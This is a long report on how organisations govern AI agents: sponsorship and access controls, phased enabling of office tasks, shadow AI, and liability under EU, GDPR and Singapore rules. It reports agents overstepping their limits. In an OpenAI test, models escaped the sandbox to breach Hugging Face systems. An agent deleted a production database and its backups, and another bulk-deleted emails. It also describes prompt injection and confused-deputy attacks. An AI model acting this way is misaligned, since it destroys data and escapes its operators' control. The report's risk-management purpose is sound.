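Suppose the head of accounts resigns while the agent is still in use. Microsoft states in its overview that sponsorship passes automatically to her manager, but in its setup instructions it describes the transfer as a task that an administrator adds to a workflow for people who leave or change jobs. Simform concludes that sponsorship does not transfer without the workflow, and that the workflow needs the departing person's manager to be on record. In Simform's example, a finance manager leaves in September, but her department head left in June and nobody had recorded a replacement, so her agent keeps running under a former employee's name.

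Microsoft's deployment guidance gives a third version, in which sponsorship passes to the manager without a workflow but nobody receives a notice. An administrator can find out which version is true by disabling a test account that sponsors a harmless agent.

In each of these descriptions, the agent keeps running. An employee's own access ends when the company closes her account, but her agent has its own account and keeps its permissions. Even if sponsorship transfers automatically, the workflow matters because it notifies the manager that he is now responsible for the agent. A manager who doesn't know that he sponsors the invoice agent won't question its emails to suppliers.

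A company can reduce the risk by making a group the sponsor, so that the agent still has a sponsor if one member resigns. But every member of the group then has a sponsor's powers, and it may be unclear which of them is supposed to monitor the agent. For an agent that can change financial records, two named sponsors would probably be better, with one from outside the accounts department.

### How Microsoft governs its own agents

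Microsoft's IT organisation avoids part of the succession problem by deleting an employee's personal agents when the employee leaves. Team agents continue only if people keep confirming that they are accountable for them. *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* is Microsoft's own account of tools it sells, but it is unusually detailed about which agents get a review.

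Any employee may build an agent that only retrieves information from Microsoft 365. The IT organisation does not review such an agent beforehand, but removes it if someone complains. Copilot Studio agents can also take actions, and an employee can share a simple one with up to ten people from a personal workspace. A custom agent must pass reviews for security, privacy, accessibility and responsible AI before it goes into the company's catalogue. An agent that answers employees' questions about IT and personnel matters also went to European works councils, which represent staff, because it could access personal information.

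Professional developers must register a new agent and are expected to meet the company's policies within 14 days. In Microsoft's experience, agents tend to fall out of compliance when the policies change, since an agent that has passed its review may break a rule written later.

By August 2026 Microsoft had hundreds of thousands of agents, too many for manual reviews, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026). Administrators instead used automated rules to find the agents that most needed attention, based on their permissions, connectors and use. Microsoft acknowledged that this approach was unfinished. To the surprise of Garima Tiwari, a product manager there, the technology was less difficult than getting the IT, security, identity, product and business teams to look at the same information every week and act on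 it.

Microsoft's experience makes it plausible that a large company can keep an inventory of its agents, but it is weaker evidence that the inventory prevents harm. The company names the measures it tracks, including how many agents comply and how long it takes to fix those that don't, but results on those measures would be more persuasive than a description of the process. Few customers start from the same position. A firm with one administrator, for example, cannot copy Microsoft's weekly meeting of five teams. *Agent 365*, a set of Microsoft slides by Mani and Bandyopadhyay (2026), cites a Deloitte survey in which only 21% of companies reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

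### Employees, agents and service accounts

The main objection is that permissions are only part of what restrains an employee. Suppose the clerk's account allows her to change suppliers' bank details, and she receives an email asking her to send a supplier's payments to a new bank account. She knows that the company telephones suppliers before making such changes, to guard against fraud, and that she could lose her job if she went ahead without that check. She may refuse even though the software would let her make the change. Her employer can give her fairly broad access because it also relies on her judgement and her wish to keep her job.

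An agent with the same access has nothing to lose by breaking a rule. It may be able to explain why the company telephones suppliers, since language models are good at explaining rules, but it may not apply the rule when a persuasive email arrives. Under30CEO's *Copilot for Business Becomes Microsoft's New Office Front Door* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, conceded at the company's conference in November 2026 that nobody can fully explain how large models reach their answers. He proposed limiting what agents may do, and pointed to the separate identity and record of actions that come with each of Microsoft's new Autopilot agents. Such records may be incomplete.

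Defenders of Microsoft's view can reply that companies already manage accounts used by programs. A program that backs up files every night, for example, has a service account. Nobody can discipline the program or explain a policy to it, so the company limits what the account can reach and makes a person responsible for it. Entra already lets such programs request access packages much as agents do.

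This reply answers the point about accountability fairly well, because a sponsor can be held to account even if an agent can't. It answers the point about judgement less well. A list of the backup program's permissions nearly describes what it will do every night, but a list of the invoice agent's permissions doesn't. Giving an agent all the access of the clerk whose work it takes over would be a mistake, because the company would be extending to the agent the trust it had placed in her. A sponsor needs to check what the agent has been doing as well as whether it still needs its account.

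Sure describes a hypothetical customer-support agent that follows its instructions but still causes trouble. It might consult a policy the company has replaced, or use a tool with broader permissions than the employee it is helping. Good account management could catch the excessive permissions but not the outdated policy, so Sure also proposes controls on the information an agent uses and on each action it takes.

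Incident records could show which side is closer to the truth. For each harmful action by an agent, an investigator would check whether the agent had access it didn't need, had no active sponsor, or should already have been retired. If most cases fit one of those descriptions, Microsoft's approach addresses the main problem and companies mostly need to carry it out properly. If in most cases a well-documented agent with a current sponsor and suitable permissions still changed the wrong record, the objection matters more.

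A company can collect some of this evidence itself. It could count how often sponsors let an agent's access lapse. If they extend every access package, the expiry dates are probably a formality. It could also check how many of its existing service accounts have a responsible person who still works there and knows what the account is for. If it has lost track of the accounts that run its backups, it has little reason to expect to do better with agents, which employees can create in an afternoon.

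## The case for keeping agents to low-risk tasks for now

An invoice agent can have its own account, an active sponsor and an expiry date on its access, and still promise a payment to the wrong supplier. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in four other countries are more cautious than Microsoft. Their joint guidance of 1 May 2026, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

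The agencies base their argument largely on the poor state of testing. Slightly rewording a task can change the result of an agent's security test, and tests reproduce only part of what the agent will meet at work. Until tests and standards improve, the agencies want organisations to "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" and to put containing and undoing mistakes ahead of saving time. They also suggest asking whether a job needs an agent at all, since dropping a low-value procedure may be safer than automating it.

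Like Microsoft, the agencies want each agent to have its own identity, be listed in a registry and have only the access its task needs. But they warn that rules designed for people don't always work for agents. They therefore see good account management as a precondition for using agents, but don't think it justifies giving agents sensitive work.

### Five kinds of risk

The agencies' first category is privilege risk, which arises when an agent has more access than its task needs. One of their examples is a calendar agent that can read everyone's meetings, not just those of the person asking. A junior employee could use it to find out when the board is discussing redundancies, a meeting her own account would not show her. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy" because someone with less access than the agent gets it to act for her.

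Design and configuration risks come from how people put the system together. In the agencies' scenario, a company adds a scheduling tool to its customer-support agent without properly reviewing the tool's permissions. As with the procurement agent, the attacker gets in through this minor tool. Because the software checks access only when the agent starts, the attacker can change customers' accounts and reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

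Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted. An agent told to keep a server running as much as possible, for example, might turn off security updates because they require a restart. The agencies also include a case in which an employee outside the IT department asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. This case fits equally well under privilege, because the agent could not have deleted the logs without write access to them.

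Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. At a furniture shop, for instance, one agent might look up delivery dates, a second write to customers and a third book the vans. If the first agent invents a date, the others will probably treat it as true, and the shop will have promised customers that date before any employee sees the error.

Agents also pose accountability risks because it can be hard to establish why something happened. When several agents share the work of approving a payment and the wrong amount goes out, the records may be scattered across different systems, and no single agent made the whole decision. Repeating the request may not reveal the cause, because an agent can act differently the second time.

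### What the agencies ask of an organisation

Before deployment, an organisation should work out what could go wrong and decide who is responsible for the risk. The agencies recommend trying the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where its mistakes do no damage, and having testers attack it there. Staff should also rehearse what they would do if an attacker took control of the agent.

A deployed agent should start with little access and few possible actions. The organisation expands both in stages if the agent does well and reduces them if it fails. When the agent is uncertain, it should stop and refer the matter to a person. It should also be unable to alter its own activity logs.

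Once the agent is in regular use, staff monitor what it does and any changes in its permissions. A person approves any high-impact action. The organisation also periodically compares its registry with the agents that are actually running.

Much of the guidance is for the companies that build agents. An administrator who buys ChatGPT or Claude cannot set up a cryptographic check that the agent's code is unmodified, but she can ask the provider what it does instead. She has more control over which tasks, connectors and people to start with.

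On 24 July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the core of this advice after OpenAI tested the hacking ability of several models on a benchmark. To get the solution, the models exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software, reached the internet from the test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, and the directorate stressed that the test did not reflect normal use. The test is therefore weak evidence about an invoice agent, but it shows that these models pursued an assigned goal beyond the limits their testers intended.

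The July advice is more encouraging than the May guidance. The directorate wants organisations to keep adopting AI, starting with lower-risk uses and extending an agent's autonomy "only as confidence and assurance measures mature". This helps explain why the May guidance requires approval for high-impact actions even though it limits agents to low-risk tasks. The limit makes most sense as a starting point. The directorate also asks for a way to interrupt a running agent. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar interim advice in August, saying organisations should be able to "pull the plug" quickly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

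### Ten office tasks in order

The agencies leave each organisation to decide which tasks are low-risk, and suggest rating an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* offers a simpler method that also suits office work. It sorts actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, and requires approval wherever a mistake would spread widely or could not be fixed quickly.

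The table below sorts ten tasks at an ordinary company by whether the company can undo a mistake and how sensitive the information is. The ratings are judgements, and a hospital or a law firm would rate several tasks differently.

| Task | Can the company undo a mistake? | Sensitivity | When to enable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect public information about competitors | Nothing to undo | Low | First |
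| Update a project tracker | Easily | Low | First |
| Book rooms and move internal meetings | Easily | Low | First |
| Label messages in a shared enquiries mailbox | Easily | Medium | Second |
| Draft replies to customers for staff to send | Easily, until someone sends them | Medium | Second |
| Correct the due date on an invoice | Easily, until the company pays | Medium | Third, with approval |
| Email a supplier | No | Medium | Third, with approval of each message |
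| Answer questions from salary records | No, once someone has seen the answer | High | Not for now |
| Delete old files from a shared drive | Only from a backup | Varies | Not for now |
| Pay an invoice | Rarely | High | Not for now |

The administrator would enable public research first. The agent needs no connector for this, so even if a web page contains a prompt injection, the agent has no company files to leak. The project tracker and room bookings can follow soon after, because colleagues will usually notice a wrong entry and can correct it in a minute.

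Salary records also need the sensitivity test. A rule that allowed all reading would let the agent answer questions about salaries from the start, because answering a question changes no record. But if the agent tells an employee what a colleague earns, the company can't take the information back.

Backups make deletion less dangerous only if the agent cannot delete them too. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that an agent at PocketOS, which provides software for automotive businesses, deleted an entire production database and its backups after running into mismatched credentials during a routine task. According to the chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation.

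Sometimes an organisation can redesign a task to make it safe enough to enable earlier. For example, an agent could move old files to an archive folder, and a person could empty the folder after a month. *Tips for Leaders* gives a similar example from network security, in which the agent disables unused firewall rules instead of deleting them.

Under this scheme, the agent would at first do only part of what the clerk with the late invoice asked for. It could find the invoice, point out that the due date looks wrong and draft the letter, but she would correct the record and send the letter herself.

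The administrator can start by creating a role for a pilot group, enabling only the connectors its tasks need, and leaving write actions off except in the tracker and the calendar. After a month she has to decide whether to allow more. Suppose the agent has made 100 changes and nobody has found a mistake. If each change has the same independent chance of error, an agent that gets 3% of its changes wrong would have a record this clean only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048), and one that gets 1% wrong would have it about 37% of the time. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a 3% error rate but poor evidence against a 1% rate, and a 1% rate is tolerable for room bookings but not for payments. She also learns almost nothing about how the agent handles attacks, because there may have been no attacker writing to it that month.

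*Tips for Leaders* recommends giving each level of autonomy an expiry date. After that date, the more independent agents need approval again until the accountable person renews their autonomy. It also recommends setting a threshold that triggers an earlier review, such as people undoing two of the agent's actions in a quarter.

### When the approved agent does too little

The tasks an administrator would enable first are mostly the ones that save the least time. A clerk whose approved agent can book rooms but can't write to suppliers may look for another agent that can. If she connects it to her work mailbox without asking, the roles, approval rules and logs her employer uses for its own agents don't apply to it. The restriction may then increase the risk it was meant to reduce. In TechRadar's *What employee adoption of Shadow AI is telling the enterprise*, an executive at Kore.ai, which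 sells AI agents to companies, makes a similar argument, pointing out that blocking other tools does not make the approved one more useful.

"Shadow AI", meaning AI that people use at work without their employer's approval, is probably common. In Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*, 71% of 2,003 UK employees said they had used unapproved consumer AI at work. Microsoft, which commissioned the survey in October 2025, sells AI tools to employers. The questions were about AI assistants, not agents, and the answers only partly support the objection. While 28% said their company offered no approved option, 41% said they used consumer tools because they were used to them in their personal lives.

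Surveys about agents also come from companies that sell a remedy. Optro, which sells governance software, found that 45% of respondents knew or suspected that agents often went into use "without formal approval or review", according to IT Brew's *AI agents continue to drive tech industry*. Dashlane, which sells protection for passwords and other credentials, surveyed 1,000 UK workers and 250 IT executives. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Fifth of UK Employees Share Passwords with AI* reports that 92% of the executives were confident that they knew of every agent in their organisation, while 25% of the workers used AI tools their employer did not know about. The magazine treats these answers as contradictory, but the workers may have meant chatbots rather than agents, and they may not have worked for the same organisations as the executives. Dashlane also found that 15% of the workers had given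 an AI tool access to something they later found it should not have reached, and 45% of that group said the access was still active.

These surveys show that unapproved use exists, but not that restrictions cause it. Testing that would require comparing similar companies with strict and loose rules, or counting the unapproved agents at one company before and after it tightened its rules. Acora, a consultancy, offers slightly more direct evidence. It found that Google searches for "unblocked AI" rose 24% in the year to September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Workers are increasingly looking for ways to hide their AI usage*, though students may have made some of those searches.

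The NCSC helped write the May guidance, but it accepts the objection's account of why people turn to unapproved tools. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* reports its warning in September 2026 that employees will probably keep adopting new AI services before their employers have assessed them wherever security policies "cannot meet business needs". The NCSC called on organisations to find out what their staff use and why. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* adds that it wants organisations to reduce unapproved use without expecting to eliminate it. But the NCSC relied on Microsoft's 71% figure to show that unapproved use is widespread, so its warning is not independent evidence of the scale.

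Employees can start using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, without any administrator. It runs on a person's own computer, where it can check files, browse the web, send messages and work on a schedule while its owner sleeps. The United Nations University's *Multi-User OpenClaw* reports that by April 2026 it had 363,000 stars on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Stars are closer to bookmarks than to installations, so the number of users is uncertain. Palazzolo's *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* reports that OpenClaw started deleting emails in bulk from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on AI alignment. Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies have warned employees not to install OpenClaw on office devices.

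Some employers banned OpenClaw early. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*, which quotes an article in Wired, describes two cases from January 2026. Massive, which sells internet proxy tools, warned its staff before any of them had installed it. At Valere, a software company, an employee mentioned OpenClaw in an internal channel for new technology, and the president quickly replied that it was strictly banned. Colleagues who read that reply may be less inclined to raise such tools openly, though neither case shows staff defying a ban. The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* advises employers to make it safe for staff to be open about the AI they use, because secret use is often a sign that staff need something they don't have.

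### Finding and blocking unapproved agents

Defenders of the agencies' position can reply that an organisation can deal with unapproved agents without loosening its rules. It can search for and block them on managed devices, the computers and phones that its IT department configures remotely.

Pozin and Baroudi (2026) announced such a feature on 1 May in *What's New in Agent 365*. Defender helps identify agents running on a company's Windows computers, and a page called "Shadow AI" lists the computers where it has found them. The administrator can then block an agent from running with a policy in Intune, Microsoft's tool for managing devices. The feature was in preview and initially covered only OpenClaw. Microsoft planned to add Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, both agents for programmers. Many companies approve those two for their developers, so an administrator would presumably need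 to block them for some employees and allow them for others.

The feature did not cover Macs at launch, and it cannot inspect computers the company doesn't manage. If the clerk can open her work mail on her home computer, she may be able to connect an agent there, and neither Defender nor Intune will detect it. This gap is larger at a university, because students mostly bring their own computers.

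Searching devices also misses agents that run on somebody else's servers. Nudge Security, which sells tools for finding them, examined data from its customers' systems for a report in November 2026. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and more than half had agents on two or more platforms, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026). Employees had built many of these agents inside project trackers, sales databases and automation services that their employers already used. The data often passes directly between cloud services without crossing the company's network. Nudge Security's customers may not be typical, but its figures come from observed connections rather than employees' recollections.

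Consumer agents create a similar problem. Meta's Muse can connect to Gmail and Google Calendar. After it launched in Singapore, three government agencies there published advice for users on 6 November. They told people to check with their employers before connecting work accounts, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy*. This precaution works only if each employee knows about it and follows it.

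An organisation can reduce these gaps by controlling the systems that agents connect to. It can restrict which outside services may access its mail and files, much as OpenAI can block company mailboxes from personal ChatGPT accounts. It can also remove permissions that employees don't use, which limits the damage an agent can do even if the IT department never finds it. Cyera, a data-security company, found that people never use 96% of the permissions they hold at work, according to ITPro's *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats?*. An agent working through an employee's account could use all of them.

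An administrator could also test the objection in her own organisation. She could let the agents in one department email suppliers with approval, limit those in a similar department to room bookings and project trackers, and compare the number of unapproved agents in each after a few months. She would count only the agents she could detect, so she should also ask staff in both departments what they use, and promise not to punish them for their answers.

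## Who answers for what an agent does

An insurance broker in Dublin lets its staff use an agent that can read client files and send email. An employee asks the agent to send Mary Byrne her renewal papers. The broker has two clients with that name, and the agent sends one client's papers, including her medical history, to the other. The administrator had approved the agent, the agent had permission to send the email, and the employee had made an ordinary request.

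One view is that the broker must answer for the email, because it chose to use an agent for this work and gave the agent access to the files and the mailbox. The other is that the provider must share the responsibility, because only the provider can change how the model behaves. The two views are partly compatible, since the client can claim against the broker, which can then try to recover some of its loss from the provider. They conflict most over who should have prevented the error.

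### The case for holding the organisation responsible

The broker knows far more about this email than the provider does. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which an agent sends a document to an outside party such as a law firm or an insurer. Judging whether it should requires knowing whether the destination is public or restricted, whether the account is corporate or personal, and whether the organisation has approved the recipient. The provider cannot reliably know any of this. The broker can look up which Mary Byrne is which, and it can require a person to check medical files before the agent sends them.

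Holding the broker responsible also gives it a reason to take that care. If it could pass every claim on to the provider, it would lose little by giving the agent access to every file. The client benefits too, because she has dealt with the broker for years and may not know whose model it uses.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal reached this result for a chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares and was told he could buy a ticket at once and claim the discount later. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund. It suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, so courts don't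 have to follow its decisions. But its reasoning fits the broker's case well, since an email from a firm's own mailbox is at least as much the firm's doing as an answer on its website.

### The case for sharing responsibility with the provider

The broker can limit which files the agent reads, but it cannot retrain the model to stop and ask which Mary Byrne the employee means. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) illustrates the problem with an experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine in Anthropic's office. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock competently, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they prompted it to. An improved version did much better there, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

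A customer using such an agent could have capped its spending but could not have made Claude better at noticing when people were exploiting it. Good results in one office would also have been little evidence of how the agent would perform in another.

The provider also usually knows more about the model's weaknesses, and the organisation can only guard against those it knows about. Gardhouse and colleagues find that EU law does not require model providers to disclose enough for close oversight of agents. They add that software companies in the United States have sometimes made users responsible for managing risks they had little practical control over. Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of chief information officers and chief technology officers were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control.

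However, a provider cannot foresee every risk created when a customer connects the model to particular tools and data. Sharing responsibility would therefore mean each party answers for the causes it could have removed. That is fair in principle but hard to apply when an error has several causes. If the model picked the wrong client and the broker had no check on outgoing mail, each company can point out that the other could have prevented the email.

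A later American ruling, *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), shows how a court might hold the provider liable. A federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applications for employers. She accepted that a software company could be liable as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another, if the employers had delegated part of the hiring decision to it. She did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. Neither this case nor Moffatt's involved an AI agent acting through tools, so they are only analogies. Together they suggest that a court could hold the provider responsible as well as the organisation.

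### Who should decide, and who should pay

Wang's main concern is who should have the final say over an agent's actions. Wang argues that the provider should decide whether to release a dangerous capability, because it sees the evidence of danger earliest, and that the organisation should decide whether a particular action goes ahead under its own policies. An action that carries both kinds of risk should need clearance from both the provider and the organisation. Under this division, the decision to allow or refuse the email to Mary Byrne belonged to the broker.

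Wang's main reason is that whoever bears the consequences of an action should have authority over it. This is a good reason to give the broker control of its own email, but it cannot be used to decide who should pay when an email goes wrong, because it depends on the assumption that the broker pays. If a legislature made providers pay for agents' mistakes, the same reasoning would give providers a claim to approve their customers' emails.

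Wang also rates the two candidates on six criteria, and the provider scores higher only on spotting dangerous capabilities. But Wang chose the criteria and uses the comparison to recommend a scheme called Proof-Carrying Agent Actions. Wang acknowledges that being close to the scheme may have biased the analysis.

The scheme could be useful even to someone who rejects the argument for it. It keeps a single record for each important action, covering the check beforehand, the approval and the result. The organisation could keep using the same kind of record if it changed providers. In the broker's case, the record would show which client the agent selected, who approved the email and what the email contained.

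### When an office or school agent is high-risk in the EU

The European Union's AI Act gives providers and deployers separate duties, but most of them apply only to "high-risk" systems. When an office or school agent falls into this category, it is usually because of its intended use. The Act lists eight areas, including education, employment and access to certain essential services. The table applies that list to some tasks an administrator might enable.

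| What the organisation uses the agent for | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Sending renewal papers to insurance clients | Not normally |
| Setting individuals' prices for health or life insurance | Yes |
| Booking rooms for job interviews | Not normally |
| Ranking job applicants | Yes |
| Assigning work according to employees' behaviour or personal traits | Yes |
| Drafting a reading list for a course | Not normally |
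| Deciding admissions or marking exams | Yes |

Even in a listed area, an agent can fall outside the category if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, so an agent that ranks applicants by their personal characteristics could not rely on it.

The list works best for software with one purpose. A general office agent could do every task in the table, and its provider may never have considered marking or recruitment. In draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, which Gardhouse and colleagues summarise, the European Commission proposes treating general-purpose systems as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the provider's other materials indicated that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

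If the provider properly excludes high-risk uses, an organisation that goes ahead with one anyway can legally become the provider. Suppose a university buys a general agent whose terms rule out marking, then sets it up to mark exams. The university has changed the system's intended purpose and made it high-risk, so it takes on the provider's duties, which are much heavier than a deployer's. Under a 2026 amendment, the original provider must normally supply documentation, details of known limitations and technical access for testing. It need not do so if it clearly specified that customers should not adapt the product for high-risk use. An administrator should therefore read the provider's exclusions before enabling an agent for recruitment or marking.

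EU lawmakers postponed these rules in 2026. The duties for the eight listed areas now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts apply from 2 August 2028.

### What a deployer of a high-risk agent must do

From December 2027, Article 26 of the Act will require a university that marks exams with an agent to follow the provider's instructions and to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A teaching assistant who can see that a mark is wrong but isn't allowed to change it would not qualify. If the university controls the input data, such as the sample answers, it must also make sure the data is relevant and representative enough for the purpose.

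While using the agent, the university must monitor it according to the instructions. If it has reason to think the agent endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the agent and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. It must also tell students that it uses the agent to make or help make decisions about them.

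Employers must also inform affected employees and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. For example, a warehouse company that wants an agent to assign shifts according to how fast people work must tell its workers and their representatives before the agent starts.

A public university must also assess the agent's effects on fundamental rights before using it, but a private company that uses an agent to manage staff generally does not have to. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this assessment is poorly suited to agents, because an organisation does it once or at intervals while an agent's behaviour may keep changing.

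They also find a gap between the duties of providers and deployers. A provider must build in means of oversight or tell the deployer which measures to take, but in their reading no provision clearly requires the deployer to take those measures. Wang reads Article 26 as letting the deployer decide how to implement the measures, which assumes that the deployer will implement them. A regulator could also treat the measures as part of the instructions that the deployer must follow, so an organisation would be unwise to rely on the gap.

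### Whether people can oversee agents as the Act expects

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output. They must also be able to override or reverse that output, and to stop the system "in a safe state".

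Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these requirements depend on two assumptions that may not hold for agents. One is that a person can follow what the agent is doing as it works. An agent may work too fast to follow, or hand parts of the task to other agents, and people have only a limited understanding of how it reaches its decisions.

The other is that someone can stop or reverse the agent's actions. The designer of an automatic stop has to specify in advance which events trigger it, which is difficult when the agent meets situations nobody planned for. To reverse the agent's actions, the organisation needs an earlier state to restore. If the broker pressed a stop button a second after the email left, the agent would halt, but the medical history would already be in a stranger's inbox.

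The argument is convincing for an agent that sends email immediately, but it is weaker if the provider changes the design. The software could hold each message for ten minutes and show an employee the recipient's client number beside the name. She would then have information she could understand and time to stop the message.

Gardhouse and colleagues point out that close oversight can remove an agent's main advantage, which is that it works independently. Article 14 requires only measures that are appropriate and proportionate, so regulators will have to decide how much delay they expect oversight to add. European standards bodies are writing technical standards that should make the duties more specific. Many agents may be able to comply only by becoming much less autonomous, but this won't be clear until regulators and courts apply the article to real agents.

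### How Singapore divides the duties

Singapore takes a broader and less binding approach. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government regulator, launched a framework for agents on 22 January 2026 and revised it on 20 May. The framework covers every organisation in Singapore that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them, and has no high-risk category. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

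Under IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for the agents' actions. IMDA recommends dividing the work inside the organisation. Leaders decide what staff may use agents for and which data the agents may reach. Product teams test and monitor the agents, and security teams set baseline protections and look for weaknesses. Users follow the policies, attend training and report problems.

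At the consultancy PwC Singapore, for example, a "use case owner" answers for whether an agent that drafts reports is suitable and has proper human oversight. The team that built the agent handles its design, safeguards and updates, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. This division works for reports because a draft has no effect until somebody uses it. For agents that act, IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible steps, such as sending communications. A company that followed this advice would have had someone approve the agent's email to Mary Byrne before it was sent.

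The revised framework also distinguishes companies that provide the platform from those that build an agent or application on it, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) explains. One company can have several of these roles. If an employee of the broker builds a workspace agent in ChatGPT, that employee is also doing part of a developer's job, perhaps without a developer's training.

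The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) divides responsibility in more detail. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the document, which sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. For each principle, it lists what the companies that develop agents should do and what the organisations that deploy them should do. Six of the ten directly concern an administrator's work.

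| Principle | Agent developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limit permissions to the current task and check access before a tool runs | Adapt the limits to its own work and decide which actions need fresh authorisation |
| Auditability | Build logs that capture inputs, tool use and results | Protect the logs and use them for alerts and investigations |
| Validated deployment | Build tests of how the agent behaves | Decide how much autonomy to allow and when to change it |
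| Interruptibility | Build ways to stop or redirect the agent that do not depend on the agent itself | Decide what should trigger an intervention |
| Legibility | Make the agent's plans and choices understandable | Decide which important decisions the agent must point out to users |
| Human oversight | Build ways for the agent to pause and ask | Choose the form of oversight according to risk and reversibility |

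In nearly every row, the developer builds a control and the deployer decides how to use it, so a workable test of fault is whether the deployer had a control it failed to use. If the product let the broker require approval for email and the broker left the requirement off, the broker is mainly at fault. If the product offered no such control, the provider bears more of the responsibility, although the broker still chose to connect the agent to its mailbox.

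The Consensus is a synthesis of research and industry practice, and nobody can sue for a breach of it. Its contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which have a stake in how these duties are divided. Bengio and colleagues also say that methods for attributing responsibility for agents' failures are still at an early stage, and they name no party that could ensure an agent's safety alone.

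### What the contract with the provider can settle

A contract can set how the broker and the provider divide a loss, but it generally cannot take away the rights of the client, who never signed it. IMDA advises organisations to settle each side's obligations in the contract, particularly on security, performance guarantees and data protection. If the contract leaves gaps, the organisation should reconsider whether it can accept the risk.

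The most important clause in a customer's contract with OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft is probably the one on responsibility for activity under the customer's accounts. An agent signs in through those accounts, so a clause that makes the customer responsible for all activity under them would probably cover actions that no employee intended. The customer should also check whether the provider promises anything about how well the agent follows instructions. A promise to defend the customer against copyright claims, for example, would not help if the agent sent an email to the wrong person.

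Software contracts commonly limit what the supplier has to pay, often to the previous year's fees. If the broker pays $12,000 a year for its AI product, such a limit would let it recover at most $12,000, even if the email cost it $200,000 in compensation, legal fees and lost business. Large customers may be able to negotiate a higher limit, but a small firm usually has to accept the standard terms or buy something else.

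The broker can also ask the provider for information that would help it avoid a claim. IMDA suggests requesting disclosures about what an agent can do and how it handles data, along with logs of the tools it uses. If the provider cannot supply these, the broker could keep the agent away from sensitive files. The pharmaceutical company MSD similarly confines agents that come with purchased software to that software by default, because their makers may not have tested them thoroughly across other companies' systems.

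### Who answers for the email to the wrong client

The AI Act's high-risk duties would not normally apply to the broker's agent, even after December 2027, because sending renewal papers is not one of the listed uses. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already applies. The broker is the "controller" because it decides why and how to use its clients' data, so it must report the error to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the error is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Since the papers include medical history, the broker will probably also have to tell the client. She can claim compensation for harm she suffers, and the authority can fine the broker for inadequate precautions.

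The broker cannot escape a claim just by blaming its employee. In a 2024 case against the German legal publisher juris, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a controller is not exempt just because someone under its authority made the mistake. A court would probably also reject this defence if the broker blamed its software.

The administrator normally answers to her employer, not to the client. Her employer would ask whether she followed its decisions and warned it about risks she knew of. If the managers let the agent send messages without checks after she advised against it, the fault lies mainly with them. If they required approval and she forgot to switch it on, she has to explain her mistake, and they have to explain why nobody tested the setting.

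The employee, too, answers mainly to her employer. It is fair to criticize her for giving a name instead of a client number only if the broker had taught her to use the number. If she saw an approval prompt, its wording matters. She could not have spotted the error from "Send email to Mary Byrne?", but she might have if the prompt had shown the address and the attachment. She should also report the mistake as soon as she notices it, since the broker may have only hours to limit the damage.

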